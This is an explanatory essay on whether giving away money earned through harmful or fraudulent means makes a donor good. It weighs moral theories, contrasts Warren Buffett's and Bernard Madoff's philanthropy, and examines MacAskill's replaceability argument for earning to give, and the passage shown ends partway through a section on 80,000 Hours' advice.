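# Can donating questionably earned money make a person morally good?

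## What the question asks

Some people make a great deal of money in ways that hurt others and then give most of it to charity. Moral philosophers ask whether the giving makes up for the earning, and whether the giver then counts as a good person. The question is also a practical one for museums, universities and aid groups, which must decide whose gifts to accept. Moody and Pratt, in *Tainted Money and Tainted Donors*, trace the popularity of the phrase "tainted money" to 1905, when the Congregationalist minister Washington Gladden led the opposition to a gift from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller to the church's missionary arm. Gladden objected to how Rockefeller had made the money. William Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army, was glad to take such money and held that spending it on the greater good washed it clean.

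Consider a plain case. A man runs a company that makes high-interest loans to people he knows cannot repay them. The law allows it. Some of his borrowers lose their cars, and then the jobs they drove to. After thirty years he has $100 million, and he gives $90 million of it to a charity that treats sick children in another country. The children recover. The borrowers get nothing. Somebody who asks whether the gift makes this man good could have any of four things in mind:

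- Was it permissible for him to earn the money as he did?
- Is the world better on balance, counting the lending and the giving together?
- Does he deserve praise for the gift?
- Is he, all in all, a good person?

Whether a gift does good and whether it rights a wrong can have different answers, as a much smaller case shows. In *Does donating to charity make a bad act good?*, Seglin (2016), who writes a newspaper column on everyday ethics, replied to a reader who had found two $20 bills in the cash slot of a self-checkout machine and pocketed them. Before she left the shop, she saw a distraught young woman pacing near the machine and felt fairly sure the money was hers. She kept it anyway, regretted it, and later gave $40 to charity. Seglin answered that the gift may have helped the charity, but that only returning the cash to its owner would make the wrong act right.

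So the taking was impermissible. But the world may well be better on balance, since a good charity could plausibly do more good with $40 than the young woman would have. How much praise the reader deserves depends on why she gave. She probably deserves less if she wanted to be rid of guilt than if she cared about the people the charity helps. One bad day followed by remorse is hardly enough to show whether she is a good person.

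Changing one detail of the case can change one answer without changing the others. If the charity had wasted the money, the balance would look worse, but her reasons for giving would be no less decent. If she had given it in front of friends to impress them, the charity would still have received its $40, but she would lose the praise. If she had been emptying that shop's cash slots for years, nobody would call it one bad day.

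### Three families of moral theory

Philosophers commonly sort theories of right and wrong into three families, and people who favor different families tend to focus on different parts of the lender's story.

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The best-known consequentialists are the utilitarians, who measure consequences by happiness or well-being. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the strict modern version, on which an act is right only if its total good minus its total bad is greater than that of anything else the person could have done.

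That is a harder test than leaving the world better on balance. Suppose the lending does 50 units of harm and the gift does 80 units of good, for a net gain of 30. If the man could have run a harmless business and given away enough to do 40 units of good, a strict consequentialist will say he chose wrongly, even though the world is better than if he had done nothing. Now suppose that rival lenders would have made nearly all the same loans without him, so his firm added only 5 units of harm. Philosophers call this replaceability. It changes his counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens because he acts and what would have happened otherwise. His net gain is now 75, so lending beats the harmless business, although the borrowers' experience is the same in both versions.

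The harm done in earning money can also far exceed the good done by donating it. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who says everyone in mortgage securitization (bundling home loans into investments) would have to give charity "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm they caused.

Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. The standard illustration, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), is a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five who are dying. Deontologists say the surgeon must not do it, even though it would save more lives. Moral rules of this kind are called constraints. According to *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011), a constraint may require a person not to bring about the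 most good. Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute, while others allow breaking one when that is the only way to avert a catastrophe. Either way, a deontologist will ask whether the lender broke a constraint in what he did to his borrowers before considering the children.

Virtue ethicists focus on character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deep-rooted disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways for certain reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only for fear of getting caught acts as an honest person would but lacks the virtue of honesty. Asked why we should help someone in need, a utilitarian will point to the gain in well-being, a deontologist will cite a rule such as treating others as you want to be treated, and a virtue ethicist will say that helping is kind or charitable.

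Theorists in these families differ in what they take to be fundamental. Each family can make room for consequences, duties and virtues, so each can answer all four questions about the lender. The balance question therefore doesn't belong only to consequentialists, the permission question only to deontologists, or the character question only to virtue ethicists.

### Acts and persons

Judging whether an act is permissible is different from judging whether a person is good. Even consequentialists, who care most about results, distinguish the two judgements. Mill thought that someone who saves another from drowning does right whatever the motive, but that the motive has to do with "the worth of the agent" (quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist, 2018).

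An act can also be judged more harshly than the person who did it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, the bus crashes in a freak accident, and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians conclude that Alice acted wrongly because the outcome was bad, but that she is blameless because she meant well and could not have foreseen the crash.

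Praising someone for a gift falls somewhere between judging the act and judging the person. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, defines the moral worth of an act as how far a person deserves praise or blame for it. Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, imagines a friend who stops to give $20 to a homeless person, apparently out of concern for her. You would call that generous. If you then learned that your friend only wanted to impress you, you might still think that giving the money was right, but you would no longer call it generous.

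Hurka thinks that when a mean person for once gives out of real concern, the gift is as generous as one from a habitual giver. He points out that it makes sense to say "That was uncharacteristically generous of you." Aristotle disagreed, because he thought a generous act has to come from a firm and settled character. If Hurka is right, the lender's $90 million could be a wholly generous gift even though he has been callous for thirty years, but if Aristotle is right, it is at best the sort of thing a generous person would do.

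Neither view justifies a quick judgment of the man himself. Because a virtue shows up across much of a person's conduct and feeling, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that someone has one from a single act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the reasons behind them. This warning applies to a very large gift too, since it is still a single act.

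### Where the money comes from

Questionable earnings are income whose source people criticise on moral grounds, with criticism ranging from distaste to a charge of theft. The mildest cases involve lawful income whose source people merely dislike. A commentator in Giving Compass asks whether a charity should refuse a gift from the bank JPMorgan Chase because it lends to oil firms, and if so, whether the charity should also refuse one from somebody who invested in the bank or worked there. It is not obvious where this kind of disapproval should stop. A donor who faces only this complaint may have little to make up for.

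Lawful but harmful earnings are more serious because critics can point to people who end up worse off. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) describes some careers as morally controversial, including work for petrochemical companies and arms makers, and speculation on wheat that makes prices swing and hurts the world's poor. He separately classes the careers of hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers as "reprehensible", and says he does not wish to defend philanthropy by those routes.

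Exploitative earnings come from taking unfair advantage of people in a weak position, such as workers with no other job options or borrowers whom no bank will serve. The lender's money is an example. Exploitation differs somewhat from harm, because the weaker party may agree to the deal and even gain a little from it, in which case the complaint is about the terms. People also disagree considerably about where exploitation occurs. Amazon's critics believe that its fortune came from exploiting workers, but the commentator in Giving Compass had not heard of any organisation refusing gifts from MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

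Unlike the other kinds, money taken by theft or fraud still belongs to somebody else. The thief could return it to the people he took it from, which is restitution, and until he does, any gift he makes uses their money. The shopper's $40 was stolen, as was the money Bernard Madoff took in his investment fraud, whereas critics of the investor Warren Buffett mostly object to lawful business.

A real fortune can fall into more than one grade. Members of the Sackler family gave millions to arts institutions and owned Purdue Pharma, which aggressively marketed the painkiller OxyContin. The Conversation reports close to 218,000 deaths from overdoses connected to prescription opioids between 1999 and 2017. Selling the drug was legal, but Rahwan and Leuker, who modelled an imaginary donor on the Sackler case in *When tainted money should fund public goods*, made the donor a convicted criminal who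 had hidden a product's severe health risks. The grades also do not measure wickedness in general, since few people would think better of a hit man's fee than of a pickpocket's takings, even though the fee is not stolen.

One kind of case falls outside the scale. Moody and Pratt distinguish tainted money, where the problem is how someone made it, from tainted donors, where the problem is who is giving. In one of Rahwan and Leuker's scenarios, the donor has committed sexual assault, but the money did not come from that crime. We can ask whether such a donor is a good person, but not whether the gift makes up for how he earned the money, because he may have earned it blamelessly.

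### Earning in order to give, and giving afterwards

It also matters when the person first thought of giving. People who earn to give have the idea before they take the job, because they choose well-paid work in order to donate much of the pay. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Which field of law should you go into* (2013), MacAskill recommended this to law students as often a better way of doing good than a job that does good directly. His usual example elsewhere is Sophie, a graduate who can work as a doctor in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays an average of $150,000 and donate two thirds of it, which leaves her the same $50,000. Friedrich Engels did something similar, as MacAskill points out, when he worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to fund Karl Marx's research and printing costs.

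Sophie's lucrative job could be harmless. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, considers the harder question of whether somebody should work in a morally questionable part of finance if they think their donations will do more good than the work does harm.

The lender never asked himself that. He made the money for his own sake and decided to give it away at the end. Sophie already plans to donate when she chooses the job, so her plan might make the choice permissible. The lender's gift can't do this, because it wasn't among his reasons for lending. If it counts in his favour, it must be because it improves the balance of good and harm he has done, earns him praise, or shows something about the man he has become. If he gives to make up for the lending while the borrowers are still worse off, he is doing what philosophers call moral offsetting.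 Sophie, however, must estimate the harm of a job in advance, when she already wants it, and she may go easy on herself.

If two lenders made the same loans and the same gift, but only one had planned the gift from the start, they would leave the world in the same state. Most people would still want to know which lender had planned the gift.

People who consider such cases mostly take one of three positions. Some judge by the net effect, so a person whose giving does much more good than the earning did harm has done well overall. This assumes that good and bad acts can be weighed against each other. Others hold that a gift to others does not repay the people harmed, so the lender still owes his borrowers, whatever he does for sick children. Still others judge by motive and character, so the same fortune and the same gift could come from a good person or a bad one, depending on why they earned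 the money and why they gave it away.

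## Warren Buffett and Bernard Madoff as donors

Warren Buffett, who built the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, is giving away nearly all of his fortune. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest Ponzi scheme in American history, also gave to charity. Critics object to parts of how Buffett earned his money, and nobody defends how Madoff got his. Comparing the two men is a poor test of whether giving can make up for how money was earned, because they differ in so many ways.

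### How Buffett made his money

Longo (2025), in *How Warren Buffett's enormous charitable gifts reflect the 'inner scorecard'*, recounts that Buffett worked in New York for the investor Benjamin Graham, then went home to Omaha, Nebraska, to run a series of investment funds. In the late 1960s he decided that shares had become too expensive, closed the funds and returned his investors' capital. By then he had taken over Berkshire Hathaway, a struggling textile maker, which he turned into a conglomerate that sells insurance, runs freight trains and makes candy. Its market value is now more than $1 trillion. Longo, a finance professor who admires Buffett, points out that thousands of other investors got rich too.

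The economist John Kay attributes the size of Buffett's fortune to compound interest, since Buffett beat the market steadily for four decades and spent little. Buffett gives more weight to luck. In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), he credits "living in America, some lucky genes, and compound interest." He remarks that the economy gives a medal to a person who saves lives on a battlefield and billions to a person who can spot mispriced securities, and he doesn't claim to have deserved the difference.

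### What he has given

In 2006 Buffett promised to give all his Berkshire stock to charitable foundations over time. Four years later he joined Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates in starting the Giving Pledge, which asks very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. He pledged more than 99% of his own, during his lifetime or at death.

In the letter, Buffett is unusually frank about how little he sacrifices by giving. He wrote that people who put money in a collection plate go without films and dinners out, whereas "my family and I will give up nothing we need or want." That is easy to believe, since one percent of his present net worth would be about $1.6 billion. He added that he had given little of his time, which he called the most precious asset.

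Buffett has given away more than $72 billion, according to the *Forbes* count cited in Borrelli's *Warren Buffett, 96, is giving away billions faster* (2026). About $48 billion of that went to the Gates Foundation, which works mainly on global health and poverty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Buffett Gives $1.3 Billion in Annual Thanksgiving Donation* (2025) put the total at nearly $65.3 billion by November 2025, and the $11.4 billion he gave in 2026 would bring that to about $77 billion. On either count, he has yet to give most of what he has promised, since *Forbes* puts his remaining wealth at about $159 billion. Berkshire Hathaway published his promise to hand over all his remaining shares by the end of 2034.

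All of the 2026 money went to four foundations connected with his family. The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, named after his late first wife, got about $4.5 billion in July. Lake (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett is giving $5.4 billion to his family foundations for Thanksgiving* that it got another $2.2 billion in November. His daughter Susie runs the Sherwood Foundation, his son Howard runs the Howard G. Buffett Foundation, and his son Peter runs the NoVo Foundation. Each of these three got about $500 million in July and a little more than $1 billion in November.

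Buffett gave the Gates Foundation nothing in 2026, for the first time in two decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*, traces the break partly to Bill Gates's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nobody has accused Gates of taking part in Epstein's crimes, but Buffett called Gates's conduct "distasteful." This reverses the worry museums have about their donors, since here the donor was worried about the recipient.

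A gift to a family foundation hasn't yet reached anybody in need. US law requires private foundations to pay out only 5% of their assets a year, and critics say this lets rich families hold on to their wealth. That criticism doesn't fit the Buffett family's foundations well. *Warren Buffett is handing $140 billion to his family's foundations* (Lake, 2026) gives five-year average payout rates of roughly 41% for the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, 59% for Howard Buffett's foundation and 87% for the Sherwood Foundation. However, Longo describes the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation as a substantial supporter of groups that favor access to legal abortion, and some people would count that support as harm.

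### What critics say about his earnings

The most serious complaint concerns Clayton Homes, a mobile-home maker that Berkshire bought in 2003 for $1.7 billion. Clayton builds the homes, sells them and lends people the money to buy them. By 2013 it was making 39% of new mobile-home loans in the United States, while the next largest lender made 6%. In a 2015 investigation, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, and *The Seattle Times* accused Clayton of predatory selling and of trapping low-income buyers in loans they couldn't afford.

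Reporters examined more than 100 sales in 41 states. One buyer was Dorothy Mansfield, a disabled Army veteran who had lost her previous home to a tornado and whose income was often less than $700 a month in disability benefits. A Clayton lender gave her a $60,000 loan at 10.13% interest, with payments of $673 a month, and records show that the dealer asked for no proof of income. She put up land that her family owned outright. Within 18 months she was behind, and Clayton was trying to take the home and the land. Buffett had written that buyers should make a real down payment of at least 10% and that lenders should carefully verify their income.

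Other buyers told the reporters that dealers had changed the terms after taking a deposit, or had steered them to Clayton's lenders without saying that the same company owned both. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these accounts can't show how common such treatment was. The price data are better evidence because they come from federal records of the whole market. In 2013, among loans that the government classes as higher-priced, Clayton's interest rates averaged 7 percentage points above those on a typical home loan, compared with 3.8 points for other mobile-home lenders.

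Buffett answered at Berkshire's annual meeting that spring. "I make no apologies whatsoever about Clayton's lending terms," he said, according to the Center for Public Integrity. He argued that Clayton served people with poor credit and had no interest in making loans that fail, because it keeps the loans on its own books. He put the default rate at 3% a year.

A yearly failure rate makes the risk to a borrower look smaller than it is. If 3% of the surviving loans fail each year, about 22% will have failed after eight years. At Origen Financial, another mobile-home lender, the yearly rate was often below 4%, but the eight-year total passed 20%. An industry consultant estimated failure rates of 33% and 26% at Clayton's two lenders. Clayton called those numbers inaccurate but wouldn't discuss details.

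Buffett's point about incentives has some force, since a bank that sells its loans on cares less about whether people can repay. But a lender that can repossess the home may still profit from a default. Tiffany Galler bought a mobile home for $37,195 and paid a Clayton lender more than that over eight years. When she lost her tenant and fell behind, the lender repossessed the home, which later appeared on a sales lot for $25,900.

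Berkshire also issued a statement calling the investigation "misleading," but the statement pointed to no factual errors, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015). Berkshire said that Clayton's shops posted a list of available lenders and encouraged customers to compare them. A reporter who visited dealerships in Tennessee saw house-sized banners for Clayton's loans. At one dealership, the rival lenders had small brochures on a side table.

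Ten years later, in January 2025, a federal regulator made a similar charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Vanderbilt Mortgage, one of Clayton's lenders, alleging that it often ignored evidence that borrowers couldn't afford their loans. According to Michigan Public (2025), the bureau's director said Vanderbilt "knowingly traps people in risky loans." In its original reply, included in *Response to CFPB Lawsuit Dismissal* (2025), Clayton Homes called the suit "unfounded and untrue" and politically motivated. The company said the bureau had examined tens of thousands of loans and questioned less than 0.8% of them, many of which had never been delinquent.

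The CFPB's case record, *Vanderbilt Mortgage & Finance, Inc*, shows that the bureau dropped the suit on February 27, 2025, under a new administration. No court decided whether the claims were true, and the bureau can't bring them again because it dropped the suit "with prejudice."

Even if every allegation against Clayton is true, the company accounts for a small part of Buffett's money. Clayton earned $558 million before tax in 2014, while Berkshire's net income in 2025 was about $67 billion. Most of the fortune is therefore easier to defend in this respect, but that does not help Mansfield.

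A second complaint, made by the journalist David Dayen in *The Nation*'s "The Dirty Secret Behind Warren Buffett's Billions" (2018), is that Buffett favors monopoly over free markets. Dayen's opening example is Moody's, a credit-rating agency in which Buffett held 24 million shares. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" because they gave top ratings to certain securities.

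Buffett has been open about looking for companies that rivals can't easily challenge. In a 1999 interview quoted in MR Online's *Economic moats and American capitalism* (2018), he said that the products with "wide, sustainable moats around them" are the ones that reward investors. Kay thinks Buffett's success shows how much of modern business is the pursuit of economic rents, which are earnings beyond what a firm needs to stay in its line of work.

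This complaint is harder to assess than the one about Clayton. A company may have a moat because it shut out rivals or because customers like its product, and buying its shares is different from creating the moat. Buffett's pledge letter defends the system in general but does not answer Dayen. He wrote that markets sometimes produce "distorted results" but that overall the system serves the country well.

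The third complaint is about tax. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained confidential tax records, compared what the 25 richest Americans paid in federal income tax with how much their wealth grew. Buffett's wealth rose by $24.3 billion from 2014 to 2018, and he paid $23.7 million, or about 10 cents for every $100 of growth. None of the other 24 had a lower rate. ProPublica says this is legal. US law taxes a gain on shares only when the owner sells, and Buffett rarely sells. Berkshire also pays no dividend, which would have brought him taxable income every year. His tax was about 19% of the $125 million of income he reported.

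In his written reply, Buffett said that the tax code should change substantially and that Berkshire paid 1.5% of all US corporate tax in 2019 and 2020. He also said he thought his money would do more for society through philanthropy than by slightly reducing the national debt. For years he had campaigned for a minimum tax of 30% on incomes above $1 million, which Congress rejected in 2012. That rule would have changed little for him because, like the existing tax, it would have taxed income rather than growth in wealth. On ProPublica's figures, it would have raised his five-year tax bill from $23.7 million to about $37.5 million.

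The gifts save tax as well. Allison Tait, a law professor whom Lake interviewed, estimates that moving his shares into foundations saves Buffett between $33 billion and $56 billion in tax, or 24% to 40% of the roughly $140 billion he held at the time. A critic could say that this part of the gift would have gone to the public anyway, and that elected politicians rather than the Buffett family would have decided how to spend it. But the law has exempted charitable gifts in this way for a century, because the money goes to charity and not to heirs.

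### The charge of "conscience laundering"

Buffett's son Peter criticized large-scale giving in a 2013 opinion piece in *The New York Times*, calling modern philanthropy "conscience laundering." He argued that giving lets the rich "sleep better at night" while it keeps "the existing structure of inequality in place." He wasn't singling out his father, but he runs a foundation funded by his father.

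A philosopher writing on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, replied to the claim that the rich generally do as much harm in making their money as they do good by giving it away. The foundation that Bill Gates and his wife ran had saved an estimated five million lives. If the claim were true, Gates must have made his fortune by doing something as bad as causing five million deaths, which is very hard to believe. The reply also bears on Warren Buffett, since about two thirds of what he has given went to the same foundation.

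This answers only part of the criticism. Peter Buffett was complaining about a system that makes a few people very rich and others poor, and one donor's record can't show what a fairer system would have done. The philosopher accepted that the objection about "supporting the system" deserved a stronger case than Peter Buffett had made, and promised to attempt one. One reader commented that the right comparison was with the best other use of the money. Another pointed out that Peter Buffett's foundation paid for fairly ordinary projects, such as girls' education.

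Some also suggest that rich people give to soothe a bad conscience. Warren Buffett had already denied this about himself in his pledge letter, where he wrote that his family's reaction to its good fortune was "not guilt, but rather gratitude."

### Madoff's fraud

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Diana Henriques, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote a book about Madoff and met him in prison, called such a scheme "a liar with a bank account." Madoff told clients that he was investing their savings, but he made no trades for them and paid earlier investors with money from later ones.

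Madoff hid the fraud carefully. He kept old stationery to backdate documents for regulators, and he had software that made visitors think they were looking into an independent clearinghouse where their stocks were safe. He also avoided promising too much. In many years his clients earned less than they could have in an ordinary mutual fund, but their returns were very steady, which attracted cautious people. Other funds around the world collected money for him. Madoff insisted that the fraud began after 1992, but Henriques doesn't believe him. The fraud collapsed in late 2008, when withdrawals exceeded deposits and his sons reported him.

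Accounts of what Madoff took give two very different sums. The larger, about $65 billion, is roughly the total shown on clients' statements when the scheme collapsed, and most of it was invented profit. The smaller is the lost principal, the money that clients paid in and never got back. A client who deposited $1 million, withdrew $200,000 and had a final statement showing $3 million would have a paper loss of $3 million and a lost principal of $800,000. Madoff put the total lost principal at $10 billion. The Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) reported that Irving Picard, the trustee whose job is to recover the money, put it at closer to $20 billion.

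A court sentenced Madoff to 150 years in prison, and he died there in 2021. Two of his investors killed themselves within weeks of his arrest, and his son Mark did so two years later. Families sold their homes, and students gave up college.

Victims have since recovered much of the principal. By the end of 2024 Picard had collected more than $14 billion, and the US Justice Department had paid out about $4 billion from a separate fund. The money came from lawsuits, settlements and seizures, and Madoff's charity played no part in it. Madoff told *Politico* that he had "played a major role" in the recovery. Picard's office called his credibility "highly suspect."

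### Madoff's charity and the charities he ruined

Madoff was an active philanthropist, and this may have helped the fraud. In Dorf on Law's *A Possible Explanation*, the law professor Michael Dorf suggests that charities came to invest with Madoff because wealthy clients who also helped run charities wanted the same steady returns for them. These clients found Madoff easy to approach because he moved in the same circles, and he could hardly turn them down without raising suspicion among his other clients. Dorf presents this as a guess and says that it excuses nothing.

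Madoff's victims included the Elie Wiesel Foundation for Humanity and the Gift of Life Bone Marrow Foundation. The JEHT Foundation, which funded work on criminal justice reform, closed because its donors had lost their money with him. A large share of the charities he hit were Jewish, as he was. Some charities lost their own endowments, and others lost the donors they depended on.

Some big donors to Jewish causes had also been living on Madoff's clients' money. The Forward's *On Madoff, Charity and Morality* names Jeffry Picower, who with his family withdrew $5.1 billion from Madoff's firm and whose widow later gave up billions in a settlement. Donors like him had received awards and board seats for their gifts.

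Madoff gave away little compared with what he stole. The amount usually reported for his family foundation is about $19 million, which is probably what it held rather than what it gave away. Even if all of that had gone to good causes, it would equal about 0.1% of the lost principal by the trustee's estimate, or 0.2% by Madoff's own. He also gave outside the foundation, but even ten times as much would equal only 1% or 2% of the lost principal.

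Madoff said from prison, "I've made more money for Jewish people and charities than I've lost." That can't be true of the scheme, because a Ponzi scheme creates no wealth. Whatever one charity gained from it came out of somebody else's deposit. Henriques thinks Madoff managed to believe something like this while the fraud was running, because he saw clients who were doing well out of him.

### What differs between the two

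| | Buffett | Madoff |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Lawful business. A regulator sued one subsidiary and then dropped the case. | Fraud, with a 150-year sentence. |
| Deception | Some Clayton customers say that dealers misled them, and Clayton disputes the charges. | False trades and false statements were the whole business. |
| Victims | Some borrowers who have come forward. Otherwise the alleged harm falls thinly on taxpayers and consumers. | Clients and charities, each with a loss that somebody could calculate. |
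| Whose money he gave | His own shares, though critics say the public had a claim to some of it in tax. | Largely his clients', or money he owed them. |
| Size of the gifts | More than $72 billion, with about $159 billion promised. | Probably well under 1% of the principal lost. |
| Purpose | By his own account, gratitude and the money's greater use to others. | Unknown. The giving helped his standing with people who then trusted him. |

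Some of the contrasts in the table are not clear-cut. Madoff also ran a stock-trading firm that did real business, so a few of his gifts may have come from honest income, although he owed his clients billions and so had no spare money to give. Nobody can check Buffett's account of his purpose. Still, the two men differ on all six points, so someone who says that Buffett is a good man and Madoff was not could be relying on any of the differences, or on several together. This makes the pair hard to use as evidence, since they represent only two of the 64 kinds of donor that would be possible if each point could go either way.

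Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud, resembles Madoff in how he got his money and Buffett in his promise to give nearly all of it away.

Imaginary cases let us change one fact at a time. Suppose Madoff had given $20 billion of his clients' money to hospitals in poor countries, and the hospitals had spent it well. Anyone who would still call him nothing better than a thief must be judging him by something other than the size of the gift. Or suppose Buffett had made his whole fortune from loans like Dorothy Mansfield's and had given away the same 99%. Many people who admire him now would hesitate, even though he would have broken no law and the charities would have received just as much.

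## The view that the net effect decides

People who judge a donor by net effect have a good argument for counting the gift. A child who survives malaria because of a donation gains just as much whether the donor was a payday lender or a nurse. Anyone who ignores the gift when judging the lender's life treats the child's survival as though it made no difference.

MacAskill's paper on career choice is the most careful attempt to work out how far this reasoning goes. He asks which career a person should choose insofar as they want to help others. He leaves aside what people are obliged to do and how much they may keep for themselves.

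### Giving from a harmless job

MacAskill judges the ethics of a career by whether it "makes a difference," the same standard that leads most people to think of charity work as the ethical career. But his Weak Claim is that it is typically ethically better to give money away from a well-paid and "morally innocuous" career than to work for a charity. A morally innocuous career is one with no strong reason against it apart from its consequences, such as engineering, pharmacy, flying planes or actuarial work.

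He gives four arguments, all of which apply to Sophie, the graduate choosing between work as a doctor in the developing world and a lucrative job. The simplest is that the $100,000 a year she could donate would cover the salaries of two doctors, one of whom would do the job she turned down.

The next argument is that money can go to almost any cause, whereas a charity worker has to choose among the jobs on offer. This matters because some charities do far more good than others. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programs in poor countries achieve 60 times as much per dollar as the median program.

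Sophie also can't be certain at 22 which cause will matter most when she is 50. If she comes to think climate change is more urgent than poverty, she can redirect her donations in an afternoon, but an aid worker would struggle to move into green technology.

Finally, she is much easier to replace as a doctor than as a donor. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. In the lucrative job, her replacement would probably give away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do wouldn't have happened without her.

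MacAskill multiplies these advantages together. He supposes that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, that each would work at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. Her donations would then do 40 times as much good as her own work would have added (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

He calls these figures conservative, but the result depends most on the tenfold one, which assumes that Sophie couldn't get a job at the charity she would choose to fund. If she could, the advantage falls from 40 times to 4. If her post there would also have stayed empty without her, it falls to 2, and perhaps lower, since a charity that can't fill its posts will have trouble spending money on salaries. Even so, a donor with a harmless job can clearly do a great deal of good, and nobody has grounds to complain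 about how she earned the money.

### Giving from a harmful one

The Strong Claim is the one about questionable earnings. In it, MacAskill argues that it is often better to donate from a higher-paid but "morally controversial" career than from an innocuous one that pays less. He calls a career controversial if there is typically a strong reason against it besides its consequences. Fewer people want such a career, so it may pay more. His claim excludes careers he calls reprehensible.

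Suppose Sophie can earn the most as an engineer at a petrochemical company whose emissions harm everyone in the world a little by adding to climate change. If she turns the job down, another engineer will take it and produce about the same emissions, or slightly more, since he cares less about them. So nobody is worse off because Sophie took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill adds that if she could ask the world's poorest people, who have the most to fear from climate change, every one of them would want her to take it, because they would have some chance of benefiting from her gifts and no risk of losing anything.

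He compares Sophie to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 captives by killing one who would otherwise die with them. Williams used the case to criticize utilitarianism, but he thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He objected that utilitarians find the choice too easy.

This argument works only if the harm falls on the same people whoever does the job. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from her replacement, so she will harm some people her replacement would not have. MacAskill's *Doing Harm Through Law?* gives the similar case of a corporate lawyer who helps a drug company stop the sale of cheap generic medicines. She will win and lose different cases from her replacement.

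For these jobs, MacAskill relies on a distinction between harm people intend and harm they merely foresee. The trader doesn't want anybody to go hungry, and she would switch to a harmless job if it paid as well. If she avoids the most damaging trades and so does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. In that case, the good has to be much greater than the harm. MacAskill doesn't think it would be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

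How well the distinction fits depends on how the person makes the money. The trader doesn't need anyone to go hungry to make a profit. A lender who charges high interest to people who can't afford it profits by taking their money, although he gains nothing when a borrower loses a job. His defense is therefore weaker, even though neither he nor the trader has to want anyone to suffer.

MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories badly, so they produced less than they would have under somebody else. MacAskill challenges anyone who rejects the Strong Claim to explain why Schindler acted well. MacAskill is right that working for an evil organization isn't always wrong. But Schindler was sabotaging the work and rescuing people in an emergency, and those people were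 the ones his customers meant to kill. None of this is true of a trader who speculates on wheat and buys mosquito nets, so one can admire Schindler without approving of her.

### When nobody else would have taken the job

The petrochemical argument fails if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, because all the harm the worker does is then extra, and the people harmed are worse off than if she had not taken the job.

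Employers leave posts empty more often than early enthusiasts for replaceability assumed. The blogger Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that some firms have no fixed number of places. The trading firm Jane Street, which was popular with people who earn to give, hired everyone it could find who was good enough, so a person who joined wasn't keeping anybody else out. (Kuhn doesn't think that Jane Street does anything unethical.)

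Kuhn also argues that replacement is only partial in an ordinary job market. When one more person looks for work in an industry, wages fall slightly. Employers respond by hiring a bit more, and some other workers leave for jobs elsewhere. In the simplest economic model, the number of extra people who end up working in the industry is

$$\frac{e_d}{e_s + e_d}$$

where $e_d$ measures how strongly employers respond to a change in wages and $e_s$ how strongly workers do. If both respond equally, one extra applicant adds half a job. If employers respond four times as strongly, it adds 0.8 of a job, and if workers do, it adds 0.2. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, gave the same range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a comment on Kuhn's post.

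The net effect also depends on what the displaced worker does next. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, treats replacement as a chain in which each displaced person displaces another. If Sophie keeps a talented engineer out of the oil business, that counts in her favor if he designs wind turbines instead, and against her if he goes into arms manufacture.

So some of the harm nearly always remains. The lender's net gain rose from 30 units to 75 on the assumption that his rivals would have made nearly all the same loans. If Todd's range held for loans as well as jobs, the extra harm would be between 10 and 40 units, and his net gain between 40 and 70. The net gain would still be positive, but its size depends on how much of the harm would have happened without him, which nobody has measured.

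### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

*The replaceability effect*, an early article by 80,000 Hours, used the replaceability argument to defend going into banking. It compared people who worry about what they do with their own hands to someone who pushes paramedics aside to treat his own injured parents. On this account, what matters is the difference a choice makes. The article still granted that some harm remains, so nobody should take such a job without doing something good with it.

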